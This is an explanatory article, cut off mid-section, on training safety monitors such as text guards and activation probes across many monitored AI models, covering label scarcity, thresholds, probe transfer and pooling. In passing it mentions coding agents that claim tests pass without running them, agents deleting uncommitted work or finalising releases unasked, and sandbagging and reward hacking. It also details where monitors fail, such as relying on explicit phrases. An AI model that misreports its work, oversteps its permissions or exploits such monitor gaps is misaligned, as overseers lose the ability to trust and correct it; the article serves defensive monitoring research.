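# Pooling data across models when training safety monitors

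## Safety monitors, monitored models and scarce labels

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores the inputs, outputs or internal states of a deployed AI model for harm. The deployed model is called the monitored model. When the score is high enough, the operator can block the request, cut off the answer or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give that weakness as a reason for adding monitors. Their work at Google DeepMind concerns requests for help with cyber-attacks and shaped the monitors that now run on public versions of Gemini.

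An organisation that monitors many models rarely has equal data on all of them. It may hold thousands of labelled failures for two or three models and almost none for the rest, which are rarely probed. It can train one monitor on all the data, train a separate monitor for each model, or fit the monitors jointly so that data on one model help train the monitors for the others. Statisticians treat this as a choice about pooling, and it comes up wherever data fall into groups of unequal size, such as patients in hospitals or students in classes.

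### Text guards and activation probes

A text guard is a monitor that reads only the text of the prompt, the response or both. Many text guards are themselves language models, either trained as safety classifiers or simply prompted with instructions. A text guard needs no access to the monitored model's internals, so one guard can screen the traffic of any number of models, including commercial ones that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. Text guards are expensive, though. Kramár and colleagues note that using a language model about as capable as the monitored one to check every exchange could double the cost of the service. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) puts the size of a guard with seven billion parameters at about 14 gigabytes.

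An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal numerical state of the monitored model. A language model is a stack of layers, and for every token of text (a word or part of a word) each layer produces a list of some thousands of numbers, its activations. In the simplest design that Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe, the engineer averages one layer's activations over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives a single list z₁, z₂, …, z_D. The probe then computes

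s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

with one weight for each activation. A logistic function squeezes s into a probability between 0 and 1 that the prompt is harmful. Training means finding the weights that give harmful examples high probabilities and harmless examples low ones.

A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the monitored model, which already computes the activations the probe reads as it processes the prompt. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. An operator can also run the probe first, accept its verdict in clear cases, and send only the doubtful ones to a text guard.

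A probe's weights are usable only with the monitored model they came from. Two language models can differ in their number of layers and in the number of activations per layer. Even when those numbers match, the 700th activation in one has no particular relation to the 700th in the other. A new monitored model may therefore require labelled activations, a choice of layer, a newly fitted probe and a check that the probe works, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). Operators hope that probes will give them information that the text does not show, such as whether the monitored model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers dispute how much of that information probes pick up. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a conference paper, reports that probes get noticeably worse once researchers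 filter out the words that give the behaviour away.

### Recall, false alarms and thresholds

A monitor gives each response a score and flags every response that scores above a threshold. Suppose a monitor has scored 10,000 responses, and careful human labelling has found 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

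Recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor flags, here 80 per cent. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful responses it fails to flag, here 20 per cent. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless responses it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 per cent. Even at that low rate, 99 of the 179 flags are false because harmless responses are so much more common than harmful ones.

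Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 90 of the harmful responses and flag 495 harmless ones, which raises recall to 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. Which setting is better depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, which training the monitor does not determine. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold after training, on separate data, by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight.

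AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. If two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ordering, it can hide a problem when one monitor serves many monitored models. If every response from one of them scores lower by the same small amount, the AUROC for that model does not change, but its recall at the common threshold can fall sharply.

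Measuring recall and the miss rate also requires harmful examples, and a handful is too few. If a monitor's true recall on a monitored model is 80 per cent and it is tested on five of that model's harmful responses, it will flag all five about one time in three, giving a measured recall of 100 per cent.

### Why some monitored models have few labels

Serious failures are rare. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and graded episodes of misalignment by the damage they caused. Only 11 episodes, 0.07 per cent of the total, received the most severe grade, including cases where an agent finalised a release without confirmation or deleted uncommitted work. Eleven examples would hardly be enough to train a monitor for one agent, let alone several. Finding more by labelling random traffic is slow, because if one response in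 10,000 is harmful, a team must expect to read a million to find a hundred. Teams can provoke failures much more quickly with adversarial prompts, but these failures may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

Labels also cost money. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a shared public database of AI test results and estimate that rerunning its tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not including any human labelling. A text guard can do the labelling more cheaply. Bakker and Louizos had each of their monitored models answer a set of prompts, then used Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B to mark every prompt and response as safe or unsafe. A probe trained on such labels learns to reproduce the guard's judgements, including its mistakes.

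Some AI models are tested far more than others. The database of Batzner and colleagues covered 22,235 models in May 2026, with about ten runs each on average. GPT-4o alone had 4,443 runs, and five companies had made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. The runs include capability tests as well as safety tests, and coverage depends on which results were available to collect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counted outside evaluations of sensitive content, which is closer to what a safety monitor checks and includes hate speech and targeted violence. Alibaba's models had 134 such evaluations, Google's had 127 and Anthropic's had 101, while Baidu's had two, Ant Group's had one and AI21 Labs' had none. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to popularity and warn that their own sample favours visible systems.

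Models can be tested more evenly. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 121 language models through the same 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Even with equal testing, though, a well-behaved monitored model will yield few harmful examples. The tests were also black-box, meaning they used only the models' outputs, so they supply no activations for training a probe.

New versions of a monitored model prolong the shortage of labels. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, say that anyone who relies on probes usually needs new labels after an upgrade. If the original labelled texts are still available, an engineer can run them through the new version and retrain the probe with little effort. Sometimes they are unavailable because the owner has deleted them, privacy rules prevent moving them, or they belong to an outside vendor. Even when the texts are available, they help only if their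 labels are still correct for the new version.

### Input labels and behaviour labels

Whether labels can be reused across monitored models depends on what they describe. An input label depends only on the text. WildGuardMix, which Oldfield and colleagues use, contains about 88,000 text sequences, each labelled harmful or harmless. A request for help making a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it. Mohammad and Bayazıt could therefore use the same labelled prompts to train activation-based monitors for four families of language model (Llama, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen3). They had to run the prompts through each model and record its activations, but they did not have to relabel them.

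A behaviour label depends on what the monitored model does. The example in Alpman and Altun is sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. The label is 1 if the monitored model changes its answer to match the user's stated bias and 0 if it does not. Two models may respond differently to the same prompt, so a label copied from one to the other may be wrong.

With input labels, adding a new monitored model takes little more than computing time, provided the operator has the labelled texts and can record the model's activations. Behaviour labels are scarcer because somebody has to run that particular model and judge the result. Labels for harmful responses are behaviour labels too. A text guard can judge a response without knowing which model wrote it, but how often harmful responses occur and what they look like depend on the model. Pooling behaviour labels therefore assumes that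 different monitored models fail in similar ways, which pooling input labels mostly does not require.

### Complete, no and partial pooling

The University of Toronto lecture notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* introduce the three options with the task of estimating the typical level of radon, a radioactive gas, in each of 85 Minnesota counties. The data are 919 measurements from homes. One county has 116 measurements, and three counties have only one each.

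Complete pooling gives every county the state average. This estimate is very stable because it uses all the data, but it hides any real differences between counties. For monitors, complete pooling means using one monitor or one estimate for all monitored models, regardless of which model an example came from.

With no pooling, each county's estimate uses only that county's data. This works for the county with 116 measurements, but a county with one measurement gets that measurement as its estimate, even if the house is very unusual. Likewise, a monitor or estimate based only on a rarely probed model's data will reflect the chance features of those few examples.

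Partial pooling fits all the counties jointly. Each county keeps its own estimate, but the fitting pulls that estimate toward a common value. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. It is strong for a county with two measurements and barely noticeable for one with fifty. It also depends on how much the counties really differ, which the procedure estimates from the data. If they hardly differ, the result approaches complete pooling, and if they have nothing in common, it approaches no pooling. For monitors, the common value is the shared effect, and each monitored model's difference from it is the model-specific deviation.

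The University of Toronto notes also use the example of a basketball player's free throws in each game, which is closer to the problem of measuring recall. Throws scored correspond to harmful responses the monitor flagged, and throws attempted to all the harmful responses it was given. If a monitored model has four known harmful responses, flagging one more raises measured recall by 25 percentage points, just as one lucky shot raises the success rate in a game with four throws.

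An organisation can decide separately whether to pool the representation, the classifier's weights, the decision threshold and the estimate of the monitor's error rate.

The representation is the set of numbers that the classifier takes as input. Text guards already share one because they all read text, but engineers have to construct one for probes. ACT-ViT, an earlier system that Bakker and Louizos describe, gives each language model its own adapter, which converts activations into a common format for one shared network. Bakker and Louizos's own method replaces the adapters with a few hundred reference texts that every monitored model processes. The engineer represents a new text by the distance between its activations and those of each reference text. The 17th number is therefore the distance from reference text 17 in every monitored model, whatever the model's size.

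Once the inputs are comparable, the organisation can fit one set of weights for all monitored models, a separate set for each, or shared weights with a correction for each. Even with shared weights, each monitored model can have its own threshold. If one model mostly answers questions about computer security, its harmless responses may score high, and a common threshold would give reviewers many false alarms. A separate threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level is also comparatively easy to set, because it needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful.

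Pooling data to estimate the error rate is different because it changes what the operator believes about the monitor's misses, not what the monitor flags. For example, a company with five known failures from a rarely probed model could leave its monitor unchanged and combine those five cases with the recall measured on other monitored models. The combined recall estimate will be steadier than one from five cases alone, but it will be too high if this model fails in a way that the monitor is bad at catching.

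## The case for one monitor for all models

Instructions for making a bomb are equally dangerous whether Llama, Gemini or Qwen wrote them. If the harm lies in the text, an organisation has no reason to divide its labels by monitored model. It can train one classifier on all the labels, so that monitoring of a rarely tested model benefits from every failure labelled on the others. General text guards work this way, but few researchers argue directly for complete pooling. The case for it comes mostly from the systems they have built and the reasons they give for particular design choices.

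### What a shared monitor offers

A shared text guard can score a new model's responses on the day the model goes into service. A separate monitor must first be trained on that model's own failures, which are so rare that collecting enough of them takes time, and until then the model runs without a usable monitor. The operator does not know the shared guard's recall on the new model, but the guard will probably catch some failures.

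One guard also takes less compute to run than many. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that handles up to 16 times as much traffic as guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. F1, the paper's measure of accuracy, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Across five sets of prompts, GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 out of 100, and the best of the larger guards averaged 89.4.

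A shared monitor is also simpler to test and repair. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) attack their own guards every week and trace each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it. When several monitored models share a guard, one round of retraining protects them all, though the same attack may work against all of them until then.

Operators who want different rules for different products can still use one monitor. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts the list of forbidden categories in the monitor's input, so an operator can edit the list for one deployment without changing the monitor's weights.

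### Which models wrote the training responses

Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on responses from a single model, an internal version of Meta's Llama. They took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had the model generate a mix of cooperating and refusing responses. Meta's in-house red team labelled the results, and three quarters of the 13,997 labelled examples went into training.

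*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used responses from more models. Its training set has 86,759 items, of which 37,976 pair a prompt with a response. Eight models wrote most of the responses: OLMo-7B-Instruct, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-7b, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three models from the Dolphin family. GPT-4 added harder cases, such as answers that comply but surround the content with warnings. GPT-4 also checked the labels of the other models' responses, and in an audit of 500 items its labels for response harm matched those of human annotators 82 per cent of the time.

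The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger set of over 1.19 million examples, of which about 59 per cent are responses. Some examples came from human writers and ordinary chat models. Because safety-trained chat models rarely produce harmful text, the Qwen Team got harmful responses from base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which lack that training. It also collected output from models that write out their reasoning before answering: QwQ, the Qwen3 series, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek models.

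Lenin and colleagues say they used several models to write the 478,532 responses in HaloGuard's main training set so that the guard would not rely on any one model's writing style. However, their safety-trained models wrote the natural refusals and hedged answers, while models with reduced safety training wrote the compliant harmful responses. The label is therefore partly correlated with which model wrote the response, and a classifier could lower its training error by recognising the styles of the less safe models. Rao and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing each of their eight models both to comply and to refuse.

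Training responses can also stay in use long after the models that generated them have become obsolete. Zaratiana and colleagues released GLiGuard in May 2026 but trained it on the WildGuard data, so its examples of model behaviour come from GPT-3.5, Vicuna and other systems from 2024 or earlier.

### What complete pooling assumes

Let x be the text a monitor reads and m the monitored model that produced it, and let y equal 1 if the case is harmful and 0 otherwise. A pooled monitor estimates P(y = 1 | x), the probability of harm given the text alone. This is the right quantity for every monitored model only if

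P(y = 1 | x, m) = P(y = 1 | x).

The assumption is that someone who has read the text learns nothing more about the harm from knowing which model wrote it. The monitored models can still differ a great deal. One may write harmful text a hundred times as often as another, or specialise in a different kind of harm.

The equation holds almost by definition for input labels. It holds for response labels as long as the harm is visible in what the monitor reads, as it is in bomb-making instructions. It can fail when the label depends on something the monitor doesn't read. Suppose two coding agents both write "all tests pass", but the first usually runs the tests and the second usually doesn't. The statement is then much more likely to be false when the second agent writes it.

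Even where the equation holds, the classifier has to learn the link between text and harm from its training data. A new monitored model may write unlike any author in that data, and the classifier may score its responses badly. Adding more authors to the training data can reduce this error, but it does not help with the coding agents, whose words are identical.

Several results suggest that the performance of existing guards depends on which model wrote the response. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) divided a set of responses to adversarial prompts by the model that wrote them. Both F1 and calibration, which is how well a guard's stated confidence matches its accuracy, varied considerably across these models. The researchers connect this to training data, because Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard had each learned from one model's responses, whereas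 WildGuard and two others had learned from several models' responses and generalised better. That explanation is reasonable, but the guards also differ in their underlying language models and the policies they enforce, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of models in the training data.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often guards changed their verdict on the same response when retrieved documents were added to their input alongside the user's query. Eight models answered 6,795 harmful queries, and the rate of changed verdicts depended on which model had written the response. Responses from Google's gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changes with Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most with GPT-oss-20B. An operator therefore can't assume that a model whose responses get stable verdicts from one guard will get them from another. Differences in style are one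 possible reason, since *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) treats guards' sensitivity to the phrasing of a response as a basic weakness.

The Qwen Team's results are more mixed. The team had reasoning models respond to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety benchmark, and asked people to label the reasoning and the answers. WildGuard's F1 was 84.4 on the original BeaverTails responses and 71.4 on the new ones. Llama Guard 4 fell from 68.6 to 59.3, but Llama Guard 3 rose from 67.9 to 72.0 and PolyGuard rose from 79.5 to 81.1. The largest Qwen3Guard, whose training data included reasoning models' output, fell only from 86.6 to 84.0. F1 also depends on the share of harmful cases in each set, so small differences mean little. WildGuard's 13-point drop is harder to dismiss, but the natural remedy is to add reasoning models' text to the common training set, which is still complete pooling.

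A guard can also appear consistent across models because it largely ignores their responses. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. A guard trained on conventional data classified only 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly, because it relied mostly on the prompt. Such a guard can still do well on ordinary benchmarks, where harmful prompts and harmful responses usually occur together. After further training on 106,043 responses designed to correct this reliance, the guard's average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

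### OwlSight: a shared monitor for written reasoning

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a shared monitor on unfamiliar models. The monitor, also called OwlSight, reads the task and the monitored model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. The monitor's user describes in plain language what to look for. The description can be specific, such as whether a user's claim that leading scientists favour answer B moved the model towards B, or general, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure. OwlSight then returns the probability that the description applies.

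Yan and colleagues built OwlSight from Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, and trained it on 17,812 questions about 8,796 reasoning traces. The questions cover 11 categories. Some are clearly about safety, such as deception, sabotage, privacy leaks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), while others concern ability, such as whether the model used a particular method or followed its instructions. All the training traces came from DeepSeek models, about three quarters of them from a single distilled model with 8 billion parameters. Because the training data covers many behaviours but comes from few models, other developers' models are a demanding test for OwlSight.

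The metric is the squared geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

G-Mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate).

Yan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its recall by one minus its false-alarm rate, then by 100. A monitor with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate scores 0.80 × 0.99 × 100, or about 79. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. One that flags at random scores at most 25, when it flags half of all cases. OwlSight uses a single threshold for all 11 categories, chosen on separate data from all of them together.

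On the main benchmark of 15,971 traces, OwlSight averaged 69.6 with specific descriptions and 66.8 with general ones. The best general-purpose language model, Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged 68.3 and 55.1. These averages are weak evidence of how well OwlSight handles traces from unfamiliar models, because nine of the 11 categories used only DeepSeek traces. The other two included traces from Anthropic's Claude models. OwlSight scored 96.8 on sandbagging by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the general-purpose models also scored well in that category. The traces for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, came from two Claude models and DeepSeek-R1. OwlSight scored only 18.0 on them with specific descriptions.

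To test transfer more cleanly, Yan and colleagues collected traces from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, neither of which had contributed to training. They kept the descriptions, scoring rules and threshold the same. Each cell below gives the score with specific descriptions, then with general ones.

| Author of the traces | What the monitor looks for | OwlSight | GPT-5.6-luna | DeepSeek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
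| Kimi-K2.6 | Reasoning method | 62.9 / 62.6 | 40.8 / 43.8 | 40.1 / 40.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Skill use | 82.1 / 84.9 | 17.7 / 23.4 | 17.4 / 26.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Sycophancy | 86.1 / 85.0 | 4.8 / 7.5 | 77.8 / 56.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Instruction following | 38.1 / 33.3 | 29.4 / 32.1 | 19.0 / 23.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Reasoning method | 64.1 / 59.3 | 35.8 / 43.7 | 48.8 / 53.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Skill use | 76.0 / 82.3 | 22.0 / 28.3 | 22.0 / 28.5 |
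| GLM-5.3-Flash | Sycophancy | 75.5 / 87.8 | 20.7 / 29.0 | 82.7 / 84.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Instruction following | 15.4 / 15.6 | 35.8 / 33.0 | 19.6 / 30.6 |

OwlSight beats both general-purpose models in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Its scores for skill use and sycophancy are high on both unfamiliar models, which is good evidence that a monitor can learn something about reasoning that isn't specific to DeepSeek. But the margins are less impressive than they look, because GPT-5.6-luna scores below 25 in six of the comparisons, which is worse than random guessing.

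Averaged over all 16 comparisons, OwlSight scores 63 and GPT-5.6-luna 28. For GLM alone, the averages are roughly 60 and 31. Yet on instruction following for GLM, OwlSight scores about 15, while GPT-5.6-luna scores 36 with specific descriptions and 33 with general ones. An operator who chose OwlSight for its average score would get the worst of the three monitors for that behaviour in that model. The weakness appears only when the results are separated by both author and behaviour, because OwlSight does much better on instruction following for Kimi (38 and 33) and for the DeepSeek model that wrote most of its training data (39 with either kind of description).

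Yan and colleagues do not investigate the cause, but the way the labels are defined may explain it. For instruction following, the correct label depends on whether the final answer satisfied every instruction, and OwlSight has to predict this from the reasoning, without access to the answer. If the relationship between reasoning and final answers differs between GLM and DeepSeek, the same reasoning can require different labels, and the equation behind complete pooling fails. The GLM traces do contain some useful information, since GPT-5.6-luna's scores on the same traces are above 25.

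A badly placed threshold could also be responsible. A monitor with 16 per cent recall and a 4 per cent false-alarm rate scores about 15, as does one with recall and a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent each. A lower threshold might help the first monitor, which can distinguish the two kinds of trace, but no threshold would help the second, which does no better than chance.

Yan and colleagues also tested how much wording matters by having DeepSeek-v4-flash rewrite traces in more neutral language while keeping the meaning and the answer. OwlSight's average over the 11 categories fell only from 69.6 to 63.5 with specific descriptions, but its score for sycophancy fell from 74.7 to 34.0. The monitor had evidently relied on explicit phrases to detect sycophancy, so it could also miss sycophancy in a model that seldom uses those phrases.

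## The case for a separate monitor for each model

A monitor trained on only one model's data learns how that model's text or activations relate to harm, even if the relationship is different in every other model. For example, a monitor trained only on a coding agent that seldom runs its tests can learn that "all tests pass" is unreliable, whereas adding data from more honest agents would make the monitor score that sentence as less suspicious. Separate training also rules out negative transfer, where training on several models' data makes a monitor worse on one of them than training on that model's data alone. The case is more basic for activation probes, because a probe's weights have no meaning outside the model whose activations it was trained on.

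### Why weights do not carry over

A linear probe for a model with 4,096 activations per layer has 4,096 weights, so it cannot be used on a model with 3,584 activations per layer. Differences in depth cause a similar problem, since layer 14 is near the middle of a model with 32 layers and near the end of one with 16.

Equal sizes don't solve the problem, because the order of the activations within a layer is arbitrary. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, demonstrate this for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Let A be the activations that a layer produces, W the weights by which the next layer multiplies them, and P a matrix that shuffles their order. An engineer could shuffle the activations, which turns A into APᵀ, and shuffle the next layer's weights to match, which turns W into PW. The next layer then computes

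(APᵀ)(PW) = A(PᵀP)W = AW,

exactly as before, because PᵀP is the identity matrix. Two models can therefore give the same answer to every prompt and still have different activations. Suppose a probe reads two activations with weights 2 and −1. If the activations are 3 and 1, the score is 5. In the shuffled model the same two numbers appear as 1 and 3, and the score is −1.

Models that different companies train from different random starting points usually differ by much more than the order of their activation dimensions. Researchers can sometimes estimate a mapping from one model's activations to another's, but without such a mapping an engineer has to fit new monitor weights for each model.

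### Where to read the activations

The best place to attach a probe also differs between models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues studied probes that predict whether answers from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are correct. For each model, they trained a separate probe at every layer for each of the first three and last three tokens of the answer, then plotted the probes' AUROC as heatmaps.

On questions about film roles, the most informative layers were around the middle of Mistral and Llama but at the end of Qwen. The best tokens were near the start of the answer for Mistral and near the end for the other two. Mistral's best position was layer 14 at the first token. In Llama and Qwen, probes at that position scored about 0.07 AUROC below the best position in the same model. These probes were trained on Llama's and Qwen's own activations and labels, so the loss comes entirely from the choice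 of layer and token.

Other results from Bar-Shalom and colleagues make the difference between models look less important. On the film questions, a Mistral probe scored 74.9 at the last token and 75.6 at the first, so the last token would have suited all three models. The best position also changes between tasks within one model. For Llama, the last token was 8 points better than the first on film roles, but the first was 13 points better when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An engineer therefore needs labelled examples to search for the best position for each model and each task.

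### Refitting a probe with old labelled texts

If the organisation has kept its labelled texts, an engineer can build a complete training set for the new model's monitor by running each text x through the new model m and pairing the activations f_m(x) with the old label y. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Using up to 10,000 examples, Bar-Shalom and colleagues fitted their standard probes in under three minutes for 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and in under seven minutes for the other.

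Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes need refitting and how well refitting works. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four tasks, including the detection of harmful requests and of personal data, and then altered the models without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases, whatever the type. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the method. In about one case in seven, fine-tuning left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70.

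The fine-tuned models were the same size as the originals and had started from the same weights, so a probe moved to an unrelated model would be much less likely to work. When Duan retrained probes on the altered models' activations, the new probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly moved the information the probes needed rather than destroying it.

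This worked because all four tasks used input labels, so Duan could use the same labels before and after each update. Behaviour labels do not transfer. Suppose the old version of a model gave in to the user's opinion on 300 of 1,000 test prompts, and the new version gives in on 120. If an engineer copies the old labels, at least 180 of the 300 sycophancy labels will be wrong for the new version. The engineer has to collect and label the new version's answers. Bar-Shalom and colleagues could label answers automatically because their questions came with correct answers, but many harmful behaviours have no answer key, so a person or a text guard must judge each response.

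An engineer could instead run the old model's harmful responses through the new model as input. The labels remain correct if the harm is visible in the text. But the resulting probe is trained on how the new model represents another model's writing, so it may miss failures that only the new model produces.

### What developers refit

In published accounts, large AI companies fit each probe to a single model. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on activations from a layer halfway through the deployed Gemini model, using only 3,175 prompts, of which 1,969 were attacks. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a linear probe trained on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects.

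Kramár and colleagues explain how to build a probe but do not set out a routine for updating one when Gemini changes. Their method indicates that engineers would need to record the activations, refit the weights and check the threshold again, because all three depend on the version of Gemini. They can reuse the labelled prompts because the labels describe the prompts themselves.

The probe design can also be reused across models. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, to find new probe designs for Gemini. They trained two of these designs from scratch on Gemma-2 9B, for tasks unrelated to cyber-attacks, and the designs beat logistic regression by an average of 3.1 AUROC points.

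Kramár and colleagues also recommend saving activations to disk, which lets engineers train probes on much smaller machines than those that run Gemini. This is practical because their probes use a single layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues calculate that a 512-token text produces about 0.2 gigabytes of activations in a model with 50 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. One layer accounts for about 4 megabytes.

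Sometimes only the threshold needs refitting. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public language-model updates. They had set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, but in 10 of 18 tests the false-alarm rate at least doubled, reaching 15.1 per cent in the worst case. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. In the nine tests in the first part of the study, the researchers restored the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold, which required no new labels.

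These probes kept their ordering much better than Duan's did. One possible reason is that Shire and Kim report results for the layer they had selected for each probe, whereas Duan counts cases from six layers, including some where probes are fragile. Shire and Kim also cite advice from Das and Fioretto to retrain probes after fine-tuning and recalibrate them after model updates. It is unclear how closely developers follow this advice. Shire and Kim say they assumed for their study that a company replaces the model but keeps the old probe and threshold.

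### Text guards and the author of the training responses

Text guards take words as input, so they avoid the problem of incompatible activations. The argument for a separate text guard for each model is that models write differently, and a guard may work best on responses that resemble its training data. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters which model wrote that data. ExpGuard is a guard for financial, medical and legal conversations. Its training set contains 26,903 pairs of prompts and responses, and an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote the responses that comply with the user's request. The researchers replaced these with responses from a newer 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, kept the mix of safe and unsafe labels the same, and retrained the guard.

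The table shows the guard's F1 for classifying responses. ExpGuardTest is the researchers' own test set, and the other five are public benchmarks.

| Test set | Trained on 7B model's responses | Trained on 24B model's responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuardTest, financial | 96.7 | 96.8 | +0.1 |
| ExpGuardTest, medical | 86.2 | 90.7 | +4.5 |
| ExpGuardTest, legal | 92.4 | 94.8 | +2.4 |
| **ExpGuardTest, all** | 92.7 | 94.5 | +1.8 |
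| BeaverTails | 81.8 | 78.5 | −3.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.1 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 | −12.2 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.2 | −2.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.3 | 75.0 | −3.3 |
| **Public average** | 78.5 | 74.3 | −4.2 |

The fall on the public benchmarks is much too large to be due to chance. When the researchers trained the original guard three times with different random seeds, its average on them stayed between 78.5 and 78.8. Its score on ExpGuardTest varied more, from 91.4 to 93.3, so the 1.8-point rise there is less certain.

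Choi and colleagues think the stronger model wrote more realistic harmful responses about specialised subjects, which helped on their own test. They attribute the fall on other tests to style, because many public benchmarks contain responses from older or smaller models that write more like the 7-billion-parameter one. Aegis 2.0 accounts for more than half the total fall. Choi and colleagues cite the Aegis 2.0 paper when explaining why the older Mistral model is suitable for writing harmful examples, so that benchmark may contain responses from the model they removed.

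However, style cannot be the whole explanation. The responses in ExpGuardTest seem to come from the same process as the original training data, so a guard trained on another model's style should have done worse on them, but it did better. The results show that a guard's accuracy depends on which model wrote its training responses, which is a reason to include the monitored model's own writing. Showing that each model needs its own guard would have required training a third guard on both models' responses and comparing it with the other two.

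### The cost of separate training

The main disadvantage of a separate monitor is that its weights are very unreliable when labels are scarce. A linear probe with thousands of weights can perfectly separate almost any 20 examples, even with random labels, so good performance on the training data is not evidence that the probe will work on new examples.

A simple probe makes the problem easier to quantify. Suppose its weights are the average activations of the harmful examples minus the average activations of the harmless ones. Assume that there are plenty of harmless examples, that each of the D activations varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true averages are a distance d apart. With n harmful examples, the random error in the weights has a length of about √(D/n). The probe's AUROC is then approximately

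Φ( d² / √(2(d² + D/n)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 4,096 and d = 2, a probe with perfect weights would have an AUROC of 0.92. A probe trained on 1,000 harmful examples would reach 0.84, one trained on 100 would reach 0.66, and one trained on 10 would reach 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Real activations are more favourable than this, because they do not vary independently and engineers can use training methods that limit weight size. Duan's probes had fewer than 600 training examples each, and the median AUROC for the four tasks ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Still, 600 examples are far more than an organisation is likely to have for a rare failure in a rarely probed model. Engineers also have to set aside some of the labelled examples to choose the layer and threshold and to test the probe.

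Without labelled failures from a model, an engineer cannot train a separate monitor for it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built ACT-ViT, which trains on several models' activations at once, partly to avoid labelling a new dataset for every model.

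## The case for partial pooling: estimating each model's error rate

The shortage of labels affects testing as well as training. For a rarely probed model, we may have only 20 known harmful responses from which to estimate a monitor's miss rate. Because the miss rate is a single number, we can calculate the average error in estimating it with no pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling.

### The weight on a model's own data

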